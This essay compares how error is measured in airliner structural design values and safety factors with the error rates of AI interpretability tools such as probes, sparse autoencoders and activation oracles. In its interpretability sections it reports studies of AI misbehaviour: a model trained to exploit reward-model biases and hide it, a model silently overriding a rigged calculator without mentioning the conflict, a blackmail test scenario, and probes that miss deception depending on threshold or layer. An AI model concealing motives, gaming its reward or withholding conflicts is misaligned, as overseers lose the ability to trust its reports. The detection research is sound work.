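# Measured error in airliner structures and in AI interpretability findings

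## What a structural margin and an interpretability finding each claim

Engineers report the strength of each structural part of an airliner as a margin of safety, which compares the load the part can carry with the load it has to carry. Interpretability researchers look inside AI models, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Their findings are claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour, or about whether the model has an aim that its answers do not reveal. People use both kinds of statement to decide whether something is safe enough to put into service, so they need to know how often these statements are wrong. Aircraft engineers have partly measured this. In interpretability the measurements are recent and patchy, and most findings still come without them.

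A typical statement from a structural engineer is "this wing fitting has a margin of 0.08", where a fitting is a part that joins one structural member to another. A typical statement from an interpretability researcher is "we found no sign of a hidden objective" or "this circuit performs the task", where a circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections. What number supports each statement, what population does that number describe, and how confident can anyone be in it?

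### The fitting

The limit load is the largest load that engineers expect an airliner's structure to meet in service, for example in a violent gust. They multiply it by a factor of safety, normally 1.5, to get the ultimate load. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the structure to withstand the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

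Testing a fitting to failure destroys it, so engineers have to calculate the strength of a fitting that will fly. They use a design value (many engineers say "allowable"), which is the material strength that the rules permit a designer to assume. From the design value and the shape of the part, they calculate the highest load the part can carry. The NASA document *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) defines the margin of safety as that load divided by the ultimate load, minus one.

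If the limit load on the fitting is 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, the ultimate load is 150 kilonewtons. If the fitting's calculated strength is 162 kilonewtons, the ratio of strength to ultimate load is 1.08 and the margin is 0.08. (This example leaves out the further multiplier of 1.15 that the rules add for fittings whose strength nobody has proved by test.) The ultimate load already includes the factor of 1.5, so the calculated strength is 62% above the largest expected load. As Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains, a part with a margin of zero is strong enough but has nothing in reserve, and only a negative margin means that it is too weak. Raju and colleagues point out that many other branches of engineering define the factor of safety as strength over expected load, which would give this fitting a factor of 1.62.

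Design values for material strength are set statistically. The eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* requires a value that the material meets with "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" for a part whose failure alone would make the component lose its structural integrity. If neighbouring members would safely carry the load when the part fails, 90% probability is enough, again with 95% confidence. Engineers call these A-basis and B-basis values.

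At least 99% of the metal should be stronger than the stated value, and the 95% is how often the testing method produces a value for which that is true. If a hundred laboratories each broke their own specimens of one alloy and calculated an A-basis value by the same rule, their values would differ because some laboratories would happen to draw stronger specimens than others. About 95 of them would get a value that at least 99% of the alloy exceeds. The other five or so would set theirs too high and couldn't tell from their own data. Breaking more specimens usually lets an engineer state a higher value with the same confidence, because the result depends less on which specimens happened to be drawn.

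The claim about the fitting includes a number, a population (all the material made to that specification) and a confidence level for the material. The 0.08 margin itself has no percentage attached, and neither do the limit load, the 1.5 factor or the stress calculation used to compute it. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, states that the 1.5 factor does not cover errors in the structural analysis. The regulations let an engineer rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable, and require testing otherwise.

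### What interpretability methods produce

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses these activations to produce the next token, but a person cannot interpret them directly.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is being deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, uses linear probes, which are trained while leaving the language model unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. The researcher chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

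A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split activations into many features, few of them active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. It outputs a list of active features without names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. The rebuilt activations also lose some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers put activations rebuilt from 16 million features back into GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

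Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a chosen activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer shifts. Circuit discovery repeats such interventions across the network, or estimates their effects with less compute, and keeps the components that matter. The result is a diagram of those components, and researchers who say "this circuit performs the task" are making a claim about that diagram.

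Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of the estimated causal effects of sparse autoencoder features. A feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed before it called the tool, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

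The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on twenty models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It can be hard to tell what a correct answer proves, though, because the oracle may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026).

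In the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs without being asked a question about it. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone, and training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately.

### False findings, misses and unexamined ground

All of these methods can go wrong in three ways, and one number cannot describe all three. As an invented example, suppose there might be faults in any of 1,000 places, such as bolt holes in a wing or components in a model. An inspector examines 800 of them, and somebody later finds out whether each one had a fault.

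| | Fault reported | No fault reported | Never examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 30 | 10 (misses) | 10 |
| No fault present | 38 (false findings) | 722 | 190 |

The miss rate is the share of real faults that the method fails to report. Among the places the inspector examined, it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free places that the method reports as faulty, here 38 out of 760, or 5%. Coverage is 80%. In interpretability, coverage means the share of a model's behaviour or computation that a method has accounted for.

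Most of an inspector's reports can be false even when the false alarm rate is only 5%. Here, 38 of the 68 reports are false, because sound places far outnumber faulty ones. A buyer also can't tell from a miss rate of 25% how many faults remain in the wing, because half of the 20 remaining faults are in holes that nobody inspected.

What counts as a fault depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has no hidden objective, such an objective would be the fault, and the danger is that the search missed it or left something unexamined. For a circuit, a false finding is a component in the diagram that plays no part in the task, and a miss is a component that does play a part but isn't in the diagram. What remains unexamined is every kind of input on which nobody tested the circuit.

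A researcher can trade misses against false alarms by moving the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a probe for falsification that scores 0.979 overall, where 1 means perfect separation of deceptive from innocent cases. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The probe's miss rate is therefore 43% or 81% depending on the threshold, and either figure is nearly meaningless without its false alarm rate.

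All three errors occur in the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, meaning signs in the activations that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test but had not written that it was. As a check, they ran the tool on 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and it flagged two. Both flags were false alarms, though understandable ones, because the conversations were about designing evaluations.

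The misses came in a fictional scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail. The model wrote about suspecting a test more often than the tool detected suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, so poor coverage explains part of this. It doesn't explain all of it, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention any.

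Findings also depend on which layer of the network a researcher examines. The same team studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of its reward model (the automated grader used in training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Descriptions taken from a layer just before the model's midpoint included this motive. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through included individual quirks but not the motive behind them. An auditor with only the later layer could have honestly reported no sign of the hidden motive.

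*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later replication on a small model, collects figures for how often claims in the descriptions from Anthropic's tool are correct: 64% of the time for claims about a text's theme, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The replication also trained one autoencoder from deliberately false descriptions. That autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as a normally trained one, explaining 68% of their variance against 70%, yet more than 99% of its claims about the text were implausible. The score that training optimises therefore cannot replace an error rate. The accuracy figures cover claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but nobody has a comparable figure for the tool's claims about what the model was thinking.

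### A quantity that varies and a question with one answer

Two fittings made from the same drawing and the same alloy will break at different loads. Because strength varies in this way, it makes sense to speak of "99% of the material." The regulations allow a designer to assume a higher strength after testing a specimen of each individual item before use, but even then the test result is a measured amount.

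Many interpretability findings have no such spread. A model has one set of weights, and every copy is identical. Unless the concept itself is blurry, the model either has a hidden objective or does not, so it would be odd to say that the objective is absent from 99% of it. A percentage can still describe how often the method gave the correct answer across many models for which somebody already knew it.

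Crack inspectors are in the same position. A particular bolt hole either has a crack or does not, and inspectors can state a probability of detection, the chance of finding a crack of a given size, which they measure in trials on parts with known cracks. A claim such as "we found no sign of a hidden objective" is much closer to a crack inspection result than to a strength test result.

The comparison is not perfect. A probe that screens conversations does have a population, the conversations, and its false alarm rate depends on which ones it screens. The rate also depends on the unit counted. The 2% in *AgentDecept* is per neutral turn, so if false alarms were independent, about a third of sessions with twenty neutral turns would have at least one. A circuit can also be partly right, with most of its components correct and a few missing.

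Statistical confidence carries over fairly easily from materials testing to interpretability. Two flags in 50 transcripts is a rate of 4%, but 50 is a small sample. If the true rate were 12%, a random sample of 50 would still have two flags or fewer about one time in twenty. The check therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false alarm rate is below roughly 12% for coding transcripts like those sampled.

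Interpretability findings are harder to check than structural inspections. An inspector who doubts a result can cut the part open and look for the crack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check their readings this way, because a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. Instead, they tested whether the readings rose and fell as expected when they made a scenario more or less realistic. They warn that a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is under test 20% of the time. Researchers usually get around this problem by planting a behaviour in a model through training, then testing whether a method finds it. This gives them a known answer to check against, but only for faults that were planted deliberately.

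## Repeated material tests: how A-basis and B-basis strength values are derived

Material strength is the easiest part of a wing fitting's margin to measure repeatedly, because engineers can break as many samples of an alloy as they can pay for. The federal rule on material strength, section 25.613 in the eCFR, requires manufacturers to run enough tests to set design values statistically, and to choose values that minimise the probability of structural failure from variation in the material.

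The stricter A-basis level, 99%, applies where a single part carries the whole load. The B-basis level, 90%, applies where neighbouring parts would take over the load if one failed, as in a wing panel with a row of stiffeners. Up to a tenth of the stiffeners may then be weaker than the designer assumed. That is tolerable if the weak ones are scattered among strong neighbours, but less so if they all came from one bad batch, which is one reason engineers pay so much attention to batches.

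Until 1990 the rule required the A or B values in US military handbooks, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved other values. An amendment that year replaced the handbook requirement with the two probabilities and left the statistical method open, according to the FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003). The amendment also removed the FAA's power to approve other values, so a manufacturer that wanted to use one needed a separate finding of equivalent safety, at an estimated initial cost of $100,000 to $150,000. The FAA restored its power in 2003, partly to save manufacturers that expense.

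### From thirty broken specimens to a design value

Suppose a laboratory pulls apart thirty specimens of an aluminium alloy and finds an average strength of 480 megapascals (MPa, a unit of force per area), with a standard deviation, a measure of scatter, of 14 MPa. Suppose also that strength follows the normal distribution, or bell curve.

If the laboratory knew the true mean μ and standard deviation σ of the strength of all the alloy ever made to that recipe, it could calculate the 1st and 10th percentiles directly. On a bell curve, 1% of the material is weaker than μ − 2.326σ and 10% is weaker than μ − 1.282σ. With a mean of 480 MPa and a standard deviation of 14 MPa, these percentiles are 447 and 462 MPa.

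But thirty specimens may happen to be stronger than the alloy as a whole, or to vary less in strength. MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, a chapter of a US military handbook on composite materials, therefore uses two steps. Choosing a low percentile allows for the scatter that would remain however many specimens were tested. A further reduction allows for the limited number of specimens.

The laboratory makes both reductions at once by calculating x̄ − k·s, where x̄ is the average of its sample and s is the sample's standard deviation. For an A-basis value, k has to be large enough that 95% of samples give a result at or below the true 1st percentile:

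P( x̄ − k·s ≤ μ − 2.326σ ) = 0.95

Rearranging the inequality inside the brackets, with n for the number of specimens, gives:

P( [ √n(x̄ − μ)/σ + 2.326√n ] ÷ (s/σ) ≤ k√n ) = 0.95

The first term in the square brackets is the error in the sample average, rescaled so that it always follows the standard bell curve. The second term is a constant. The divisor s/σ is the ratio of the sample's scatter to the true scatter, and its distribution is also the same for every alloy. The distribution of the whole expression therefore doesn't depend on the unknown μ and σ. This is a noncentral t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 2.326√n. The factor k is its 95th percentile divided by √n. For a B-basis value, 1.282 replaces 2.326.

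The same table of k values therefore works for every material whose strength follows a bell curve. *Syensqo (Formerly Solvay) EP2190 IMS65 Unitape Gr 145 RC 35% Material Allowables* (Chavez-Salas, 2025), a statistical report on a carbon-fibre tape, gives the same exact definition of k and adds approximate formulas that come within 0.2% of the published factors for samples of sixteen or more. The table below keeps the average at 480 MPa and the standard deviation at 14 MPa and changes only the number of specimens.

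| Specimens | k for A-basis | A-basis value (MPa) | k for B-basis | B-basis value (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.741 | 400 | 3.407 | 432 |
| 10 | 3.981 | 424 | 2.355 | 447 |
| 30 | 3.064 | 437 | 1.777 | 455 |
| 100 | 2.684 | 442 | 1.527 | 459 |
| Unlimited | 2.326 | 447 | 1.282 | 462 |

With thirty specimens, the A-basis value is 480 − 3.064 × 14, or about 437 MPa, and the B-basis value is about 455 MPa. Testing another seventy specimens raises the A-basis value by 5 MPa, and further testing could add at most another 5 MPa.

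Small samples need a much larger k for two reasons. The average of five specimens typically misses the true mean by about 6 MPa, compared with 2.6 MPa for thirty. The worse problem is that five specimens can easily have nearly the same strength by chance, and the laboratory would then multiply k by a standard deviation that is far too small. The k for five specimens is 5.7 largely to make up for that. Neal, Rudalevige and Vangel (1991), in *Small Sample Design Allowables from Paired Data Sets*, plot the B-basis values that repeated samples would give, and the values from samples of ten scatter far more widely than those from samples of fifty.

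About one sample in twenty still gives a value that is too high, but usually not by much. For samples of thirty, the published factors imply that in 99 cases out of 100, at least about 98% of the alloy would be stronger than the calculated A value, compared with the intended 99%. This assumes that the bell curve is right and the specimens are a fair sample.

Testing is expensive, so manufacturers look for ways to do less of it. Neal and colleagues report that one major aircraft company spent more than $20 million on tests while developing a composite tail section. They studied methods that supplement tests of a few new specimens with a larger set of older results. A US helicopter company routinely used one such method to set values from six specimens tested at 180°F, supported by at least thirty room-temperature results.

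Neal and colleagues tested whether these methods delivered the stated 95% by drawing simulated samples from populations with known percentiles and counting how often the calculated value fell below the true one. The helicopter company's method reached 95% when the relative scatter of the two sets differed by less than 20%, but not when it differed by 40%. The two alternatives that the researchers preferred came closer to 95% at large differences, but they also missed it when the difference reached 60%.

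A manufacturer can avoid the statistical reduction by testing a specimen of every item, which the rule calls premium selection. An item can then fly only if its strength is at least the design value. An FAA advisory circular on the rule says the design drawing should state the test procedure and acceptance criteria. If the alloy's true mean strength were 480 MPa, with a standard deviation of 14 MPa, a designer could assume 460 MPa but would have to reject about one item in thirteen.

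### Doing without the bell curve

The calculation above depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A sample of thirty contains, on average, 0.3 specimens below the 1st percentile, so most samples of that size contain none. The A-basis value of 437 MPa is therefore extrapolated into a range of strengths that the laboratory has never measured.

This is a problem for metals because, as Rubadue (2015) says in *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)*, materials are not normally distributed. Rubadue worked at the research organisation Battelle, where he managed the MMPDS handbook, the main source of design values for aerospace metals in the United States. The handbook's analysts generally need at least 100 tests for an A or B value, partly because they cannot judge from fewer how lopsided a distribution is. They then try to fit more flexible curves, such as a three-parameter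 Weibull distribution.

So the handbook would not publish 437 MPa from thirty specimens as an A-basis value. It might publish the figure as an S-basis value, which is a lesser class. Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024) uses S-basis for values that fail the A-basis requirements for sample size or fit. The FAA may approve S-basis values case by case. The composites handbook that Chavez-Salas follows sets different minimums: 55 specimens from five batches for an A-basis value, and 18 from three batches for a B-basis value.

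If no curve fits the test results, a B-basis value can be derived without one. Each specimen has a 90% chance of being stronger than the 10th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the specimens are independent, the chance that all n of them are stronger is 0.9^n. If they are not all stronger, the lowest result is at or below the 10th percentile, which is low enough to serve as a B-basis value.

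The laboratory therefore needs 0.9^n to be at most 0.05. With 28 specimens it is 0.052, and with 29 it is 0.047, so 29 is the smallest sample that works. Crack inspectors use the same arithmetic when they ask for 29 detections out of 29 cracks. For an A-basis value, 0.99^n must be at most 0.05, so the smallest sample is 299.

With a larger sample, the B-basis value can be a result above the lowest. With 100 specimens, the fifth-lowest result is valid because the chance that fewer than five specimens fall below the population's 10th percentile is only about 2%. The sixth-lowest is not valid because the chance that fewer than six fall below that percentile is nearly 6%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

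Dropping the bell-curve assumption lowers the B-basis value only slightly. If the alloy in the example really did follow a bell curve, the lowest of thirty results would average about 451 MPa, compared with 455 MPa from the formula. But without that assumption, an A-basis value would take ten times as many specimens as a B-basis value. For small samples, Chavez-Salas describes a compromise called the Hanson–Koopmans method, which replaces the bell curve with a much weaker assumption that a large class of distributions satisfies. The method calculates a value from the lowest result and one higher result.

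### Batches and specifications

A hundred specimens from a single plate would be enough for any of these formulas but would reveal very little about next year's plates. The metals handbook therefore calls for its 100 tests to cover at least ten heats (single melts of metal) and ten lots (quantities that a mill processes together). Rubadue warns that differences between producers are often significant too.

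Specimens from one batch resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a specimen from a new batch. MIL-HDBK-17-1F therefore advises that more batches are better than more measurements per batch. Suppose a laboratory tests three batches of ten, and half of the total variance in strength comes from differences between batches. For estimating the mean, those thirty specimens give about as much information as five and a half independent ones. Likewise, if many of the fifty coding transcripts on which Anthropic's researchers checked their natural language autoencoder for false alarms came from similar tasks, they would give less information than fifty independent transcripts.

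Before calculating a basis value, the analyst has to decide whether the results belong together. In the procedure that Chavez-Salas follows, the analyst first checks for outliers by dividing the largest distance from the average by the standard deviation. For thirty specimens, a ratio above about 2.9 is suspicious, so in the aluminium example a result below roughly 439 MPa would count as an outlier. The report has to identify every outlier and give the reason for removing any of them.

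The analyst next uses the k-sample Anderson–Darling test to check whether the batches could all have come from one population. The test compares their whole distributions without assuming a particular curve. If the batches pass, the analyst can pool them. If they fail, the analyst uses a different calculation that treats variation between batches and variation within them as separate sources of scatter. Its results can be extremely low when there are only a few batches, because three batches provide just three observations of the variation between batches. Chavez-Salas calls a result a "value" only if the data meet all the handbook's requirements. Otherwise it is an "estimate", and the report names the requirement that the data failed.

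Even batches that pass may be too similar. The manufacturer of a new composite typically makes all the material for the first tests within two or three weeks, sometimes from the same lots of raw ingredients, and Chavez-Salas notes that the resulting strength values can be unrealistically high. To correct for this, analysts increase the measured scatter by a fixed rule. If the standard deviation is below 4% of the mean, they use 6%. If it is between 4% and 8%, they halve the measured percentage and add four percentage points. If it is 8% or more, they use the measured percentage.

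The standard deviation for the aluminium is 2.9% of the mean. If those thirty results had come from a new composite, the rule would have raised it to 6% and cut the B-basis value from 455 to 429 MPa. That reduction is based on experience with other composites rather than the new data, and it is far larger than any change the laboratory could get by testing another seventy specimens. Once the manufacturer has made and tested roughly eight to fifteen production batches, analysts may use the measured scatter instead.

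The material specification links the tested metal to the metal a designer buys years later. It sets requirements for the product, usually including a minimum strength for every delivery, and often controls how the producer makes it. Chavez-Salas tells aircraft companies to assume that the data do not apply to any tape bought outside the named specification, which also controls the fibre, other raw materials and the manufacturing equipment. A fabricator that wants to use the published values must run further tests to show that its own shop can reproduce the original properties.

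In the metals handbook, Battelle defines an A-basis value as the lower of the statistical bound (T99) and the specification minimum. If 100 tests gave a bound of 442 MPa but the specification minimum was only 430 MPa, the A-basis value would be 430 MPa. This is probably because a mill can lawfully sell metal that only just reaches 430 MPa, however strong its past output was. A B-basis value is based only on a statistical bound, so the specification minimum doesn't affect it.

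These controls let a designer use a strength value without testing any specimens. Producers supply the test data, Battelle analyses them, and representatives of industry and government review new entries every year. The handbook now has values for more than 400 material specifications. For ordinary sheet, plate and bar, the FAA accepts its A-basis and B-basis values without further evidence from the manufacturer.

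### Metals that depend on the machine

In additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, a specification alone does not establish a metal's strength. The printer forms the metal as it builds the part, so its settings and condition affect how strong the metal is. The FAA's draft policy statement *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* warns that strength can vary significantly between manufacturers, between facilities and even between two machines of the same model. Data from one company's printers might therefore be of little use in predicting the strength of metal from another's.

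Stonaker, Bakuckas and colleagues (2023) explain in *MMPDS Volume 2 Framework for Material Allowables of Additively Manufactured Metals* that the handbook's organisers found their existing guidelines insufficient for such process-sensitive metals, so they set up a second volume with two new classes, C-basis and D-basis. A C-basis value is the lower of T99 and the specification minimum, like an A-basis value, and a D-basis value is a 90% bound with 95% confidence, like a B-basis value. Both new classes need a larger sample.

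Under the FAA's draft policy, a manufacturer that wants to use a C or D value has to take the extra steps of qualifying its own process and showing, for example through a limited set of tests, that its metal is equivalent to the metal used to derive the published value. If it later changes an important process setting, it may have to test again. The second volume first appeared in 2024 as a framework without strength values, and Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* (2025) still had none for these metals.

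### Errors that more specimens cannot reduce

A basis value describes the property that the laboratory measured, under the test conditions. MIL-HDBK-17-1F warns that no statistical procedure can make up for measuring the wrong property. Testing a smooth bar in a warm laboratory doesn't reliably predict how a drilled part will perform in a cold or damp wing. The FAA's draft policy therefore distinguishes between a material allowable, which describes the bulk material, and a design value, which engineers get by adjusting the allowable for factors such as holes, surface finish, temperature and moisture.

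Some of those adjustments come from more testing. The composite programme that Chavez-Salas analyses included specimens with open holes, with filled holes and with prior impacts, and its test conditions ranged from −67°F to 250°F in damp conditions. Engineers also have to know which conditions to test. The FAA's advisory circular says they should include sunlight and the heat rising from a black runway when working out the highest temperature a control surface will reach.

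The statistics don't account for errors in dimensions, loads or stress calculations. If a machinist cuts a part 10% too thin, it will carry roughly 10% less in simple tension, even though the metal has the strength listed in the handbook. The wing fitting with a margin of 0.08 had a calculated strength of 162 kilonewtons against an expected largest load of 100. If that load is really 120 kilonewtons, the ultimate load rises to 180 and the margin falls to −0.10. Testing 100 specimens of the alloy instead of 30 would have raised its A-basis value by only about 1%. The strength tests also would not reveal a bending force in the fitting that the engineer's calculation missed, because the laboratory pulled each specimen straight.

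## Prescribed factors and tests of stress analysis: what the 1.5 and the fitting factor cover

An engineer cannot check the load or the stress calculation by breaking more specimens. The airliner rules allow for errors in both partly through fixed multipliers, mainly the 1.5 on limit load and the 1.15 on untested fittings. They also restrict when a manufacturer can rely on calculation without a test. The 1.5 did not come from measured errors in stress calculations, and the rules give no such basis for the 1.15 either.

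### How 1.5 became the rule

In the early 1920s, US military designers worked directly to ultimate loads for the start of recovery from a dive, the end of a pull-up, and inverted flight. Zipay and colleagues report that the factor of safety was nominally 2.0, which engineers often took to mean the ratio of the ultimate load to the largest probable load. That largest load was a rough estimate, because nobody could yet predict the air loads on wings and tails accurately. Nobody had to inspect an aircraft for permanent bending after a violent manoeuvre.

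The Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads. In March 1934, a revision of its design handbook made the factor a general requirement, and at about the same time the Air Corps began requiring structures to survive the limit load without harmful permanent deformation. Until then, designers had used load factors that varied between types of aeroplane, and a single factor let the Air Corps hold every type to the same standard.

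*The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that engineers of the time could not justify 1.5 statistically. They relied on the safe service record of aeroplanes whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5. Because that record was evidence about whole aeroplanes, it could not separate the reserve used up by gusts from the reserve used up by calculation errors. It could also hardly have distinguished 1.5 from 1.4.

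Designers care about the ratio of aluminium's ultimate strength, at which it breaks, to its yield strength, at which it starts to deform permanently. A popular story holds that the factor of 1.5 is just this ratio. If the ratio is exactly 1.5, a part that only just survives the ultimate load also only just avoids permanent deformation at the limit load. If the ratio is higher, the same part would deform permanently before reaching the limit load, so the designer has to make it heavier.

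Zipay and colleagues reject the story that the aluminium alloy 24ST inspired the 1.5 factor, mainly because the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tail loads when it began using the alloy. They also list strengths from a 1940 manual, in which the ratio is 1.55 for 24ST sheet, 1.72 for the alloy 17ST and 1.27 for a common aircraft steel. This list is weaker evidence than the order of events, because two other early materials, spruce in bending and 1025 steel, have ratios of 1.52 and 1.53. Zipay and colleagues conclude that the properties of 24ST supported the factor but were not the reason for it.

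NASA's usual factor for spacecraft, 1.4, is also based more on judgement than on statistics. It began with a study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a military spaceplane. The engineers wanted to save weight, and they paired 1.4 with an extra factor of 1.1 on yield. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 without the yield factor. In the 1990s, a working group of NASA structural engineers agreed by consensus to make 1.4 the agency's minimum for metal structures. The group saw little reason to go lower, because the weight saving would have been small for the added risk. Moving from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, according to a formula fitted to aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950.

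### What the 1.5 is for

According to the FAA's *Certification of Transport Airplane Structure* (1999), the 1.5 rule is meant to provide a margin above the loads expected in service. Zipay and colleagues agree that the factor covers loads above the limit load, and add that it also covers deflections beyond those at limit load and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within the drawing tolerance.

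Loads above the limit are rare but do happen. A BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in 1966 after meeting a gust that was, according to the accident report, considerably above the design limit. In 1985, a China Airlines 747SP lost about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and underwent up to 5g, but its crew recovered it. Large airliners must be designed for 2.5g manoeuvres, so the factor of 1.5 alone covers only up to 3.75g. The 747SP's survival doesn't mean that the factor is really 2, because the wing of a lightly loaded aircraft can withstand more g than that of a full one, and most parts are stronger than their design values.

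A wing that bends further than its designers planned can shift load onto parts they did not size to carry it.

Thickness is easier to quantify. Under a Space Shuttle rule that began as an internal standard at Douglas Aircraft, analysts used the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum, whichever was less. For parts that might buckle, the multiplier was 1.05. If a drawing allowed 1.8 to 2.2 mm, the analyst would assume 1.98 mm. A part made at 1.8 mm would meet the drawing but be 9% thinner than the analyst assumed. In simple tension, its real factor of safety would be about 1.36 instead of 1.5.

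Zipay and colleagues are equally definite that the factor does not cover errors in structural analysis, poor design, scatter in material strength, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes or the wrong fasteners. They have met experienced analysts who thought otherwise. They regard it as good luck if the extra strength saves a badly made part.

Their position makes sense because separate allowances compound. Suppose one engineer relies on the factor to cover 10% for a doubtful stress calculation, another 10% for weak metal, and a third 10% for a misdrilled hole, each assuming that the rest of the factor is intact. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 three times leaves 1.13 for the unexpected gusts that the factor was meant to cover.

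Researchers who model structural reliability interpret the factor more broadly, as protection against errors of every kind. It does provide physical protection, since the 1.5 keeps a fitting that is 10% weaker than its engineer calculated from breaking at the limit load. But nobody has assigned a measured share of the 1.5 to analysis error, so an engineer cannot use it as evidence that a calculation's error is below any particular size.

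### Extra factors where strength is in doubt

The 1.5 does not already cover doubts about strength, since the rules require further multipliers for them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special factors*, a designer must multiply the 1.5 by a special factor for any part whose strength is uncertain, likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or variable because of manufacturing or inspection. The special factors cover castings, bearings and fittings. If more than one applies to a part, the designer uses only the highest.

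The bearing factor applies to parts that fit together loosely and are subject to pounding or vibration. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires it to be large enough for the effects of normal relative motion but sets no fixed value.

The casting factor is more informative, because a manufacturer can lower it by producing evidence. Castings, which are made by pouring molten metal into a mould, can contain pores and other hidden defects. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2014) that the purpose of its earlier minimum factor of 1.25 was to account for variability in the casting process. For a critical casting, one whose failure could prevent a safe landing or seriously injure someone on board, the manufacturer now has three options, all of which include inspecting every casting:

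| Casting factor | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | Strength test of one casting |
| 1.25 | Strength tests of three castings |
| 1.00 | Strength test of one casting, plus proof that the metal varies no more than comparable rolled or forged metal, plus continuing checks on production |

The continuing checks include cutting test pieces from critical areas of production castings. A commenter on the 2014 rule asked the FAA to drop the lowest casting factor, arguing that foundries had improved but not enough. The FAA kept it, replying that any defect that made the metal more variable than rolled or forged metal would disqualify the casting anyway. A manufacturer can therefore replace a multiplier with measurements, although the regulators chose the three values rather than calculating them from failure rates.

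Fittings have their own factor, presumably because load concentrates where parts join and its path through bolts and holes is hard to calculate. The eCFR's *Fitting factors* requires a factor of at least 1.15 for any fitting whose strength the manufacturer has not proved in limit and ultimate load tests. The tests must reproduce the actual stresses in the fitting and the surrounding structure. The factor also applies to the bolts or other means of attachment, and to the surfaces they press against. If a fitting is machined as one piece with a larger member, the designer must treat the part as a fitting up to the point where its cross-section becomes typical of that member.

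Some joints are exempt from the fitting factor because engineers already have comprehensive test data on them, just as evidence removes the factor for castings. The rule's examples are continuous joints in metal plating, welded joints, and scarf joints in wood, in which two tapered ends overlap.

### One margin worked through

Suppose an untested fitting must carry a limit load of 40 kilonewtons (kN) in simple tension. The required load is 40 × 1.5 × 1.15, or 69 kN. Its cross-section is 170 square millimetres, and it is made of the aluminium alloy whose thirty test results gave an A-basis value of 437 MPa. The fitting can therefore carry 170 × 437 newtons, or 74.3 kN, and its margin of safety is 74.3 ÷ 69 − 1, or 0.077.

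The margin depends heavily on which strength the engineer assumes:

| Strength assumed | MPa | Load carried (kN) | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-basis | 437 | 74.3 | 0.077 |
| B-basis | 455 | 77.4 | 0.121 |
| Average of the sample | 480 | 81.6 | 0.183 |

The engineer may use the second row only if neighbouring members would take over the load. The third row uses the average, which is the best guess at the load that would break a typical fitting, but the rules don't allow it because about half of all such fittings would be weaker.

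That typical fitting would break at just over twice the limit load. The 1.5 accounts for most of the difference. The fitting factor adds 15%, the low strength value about 10%, and the margin 8%.

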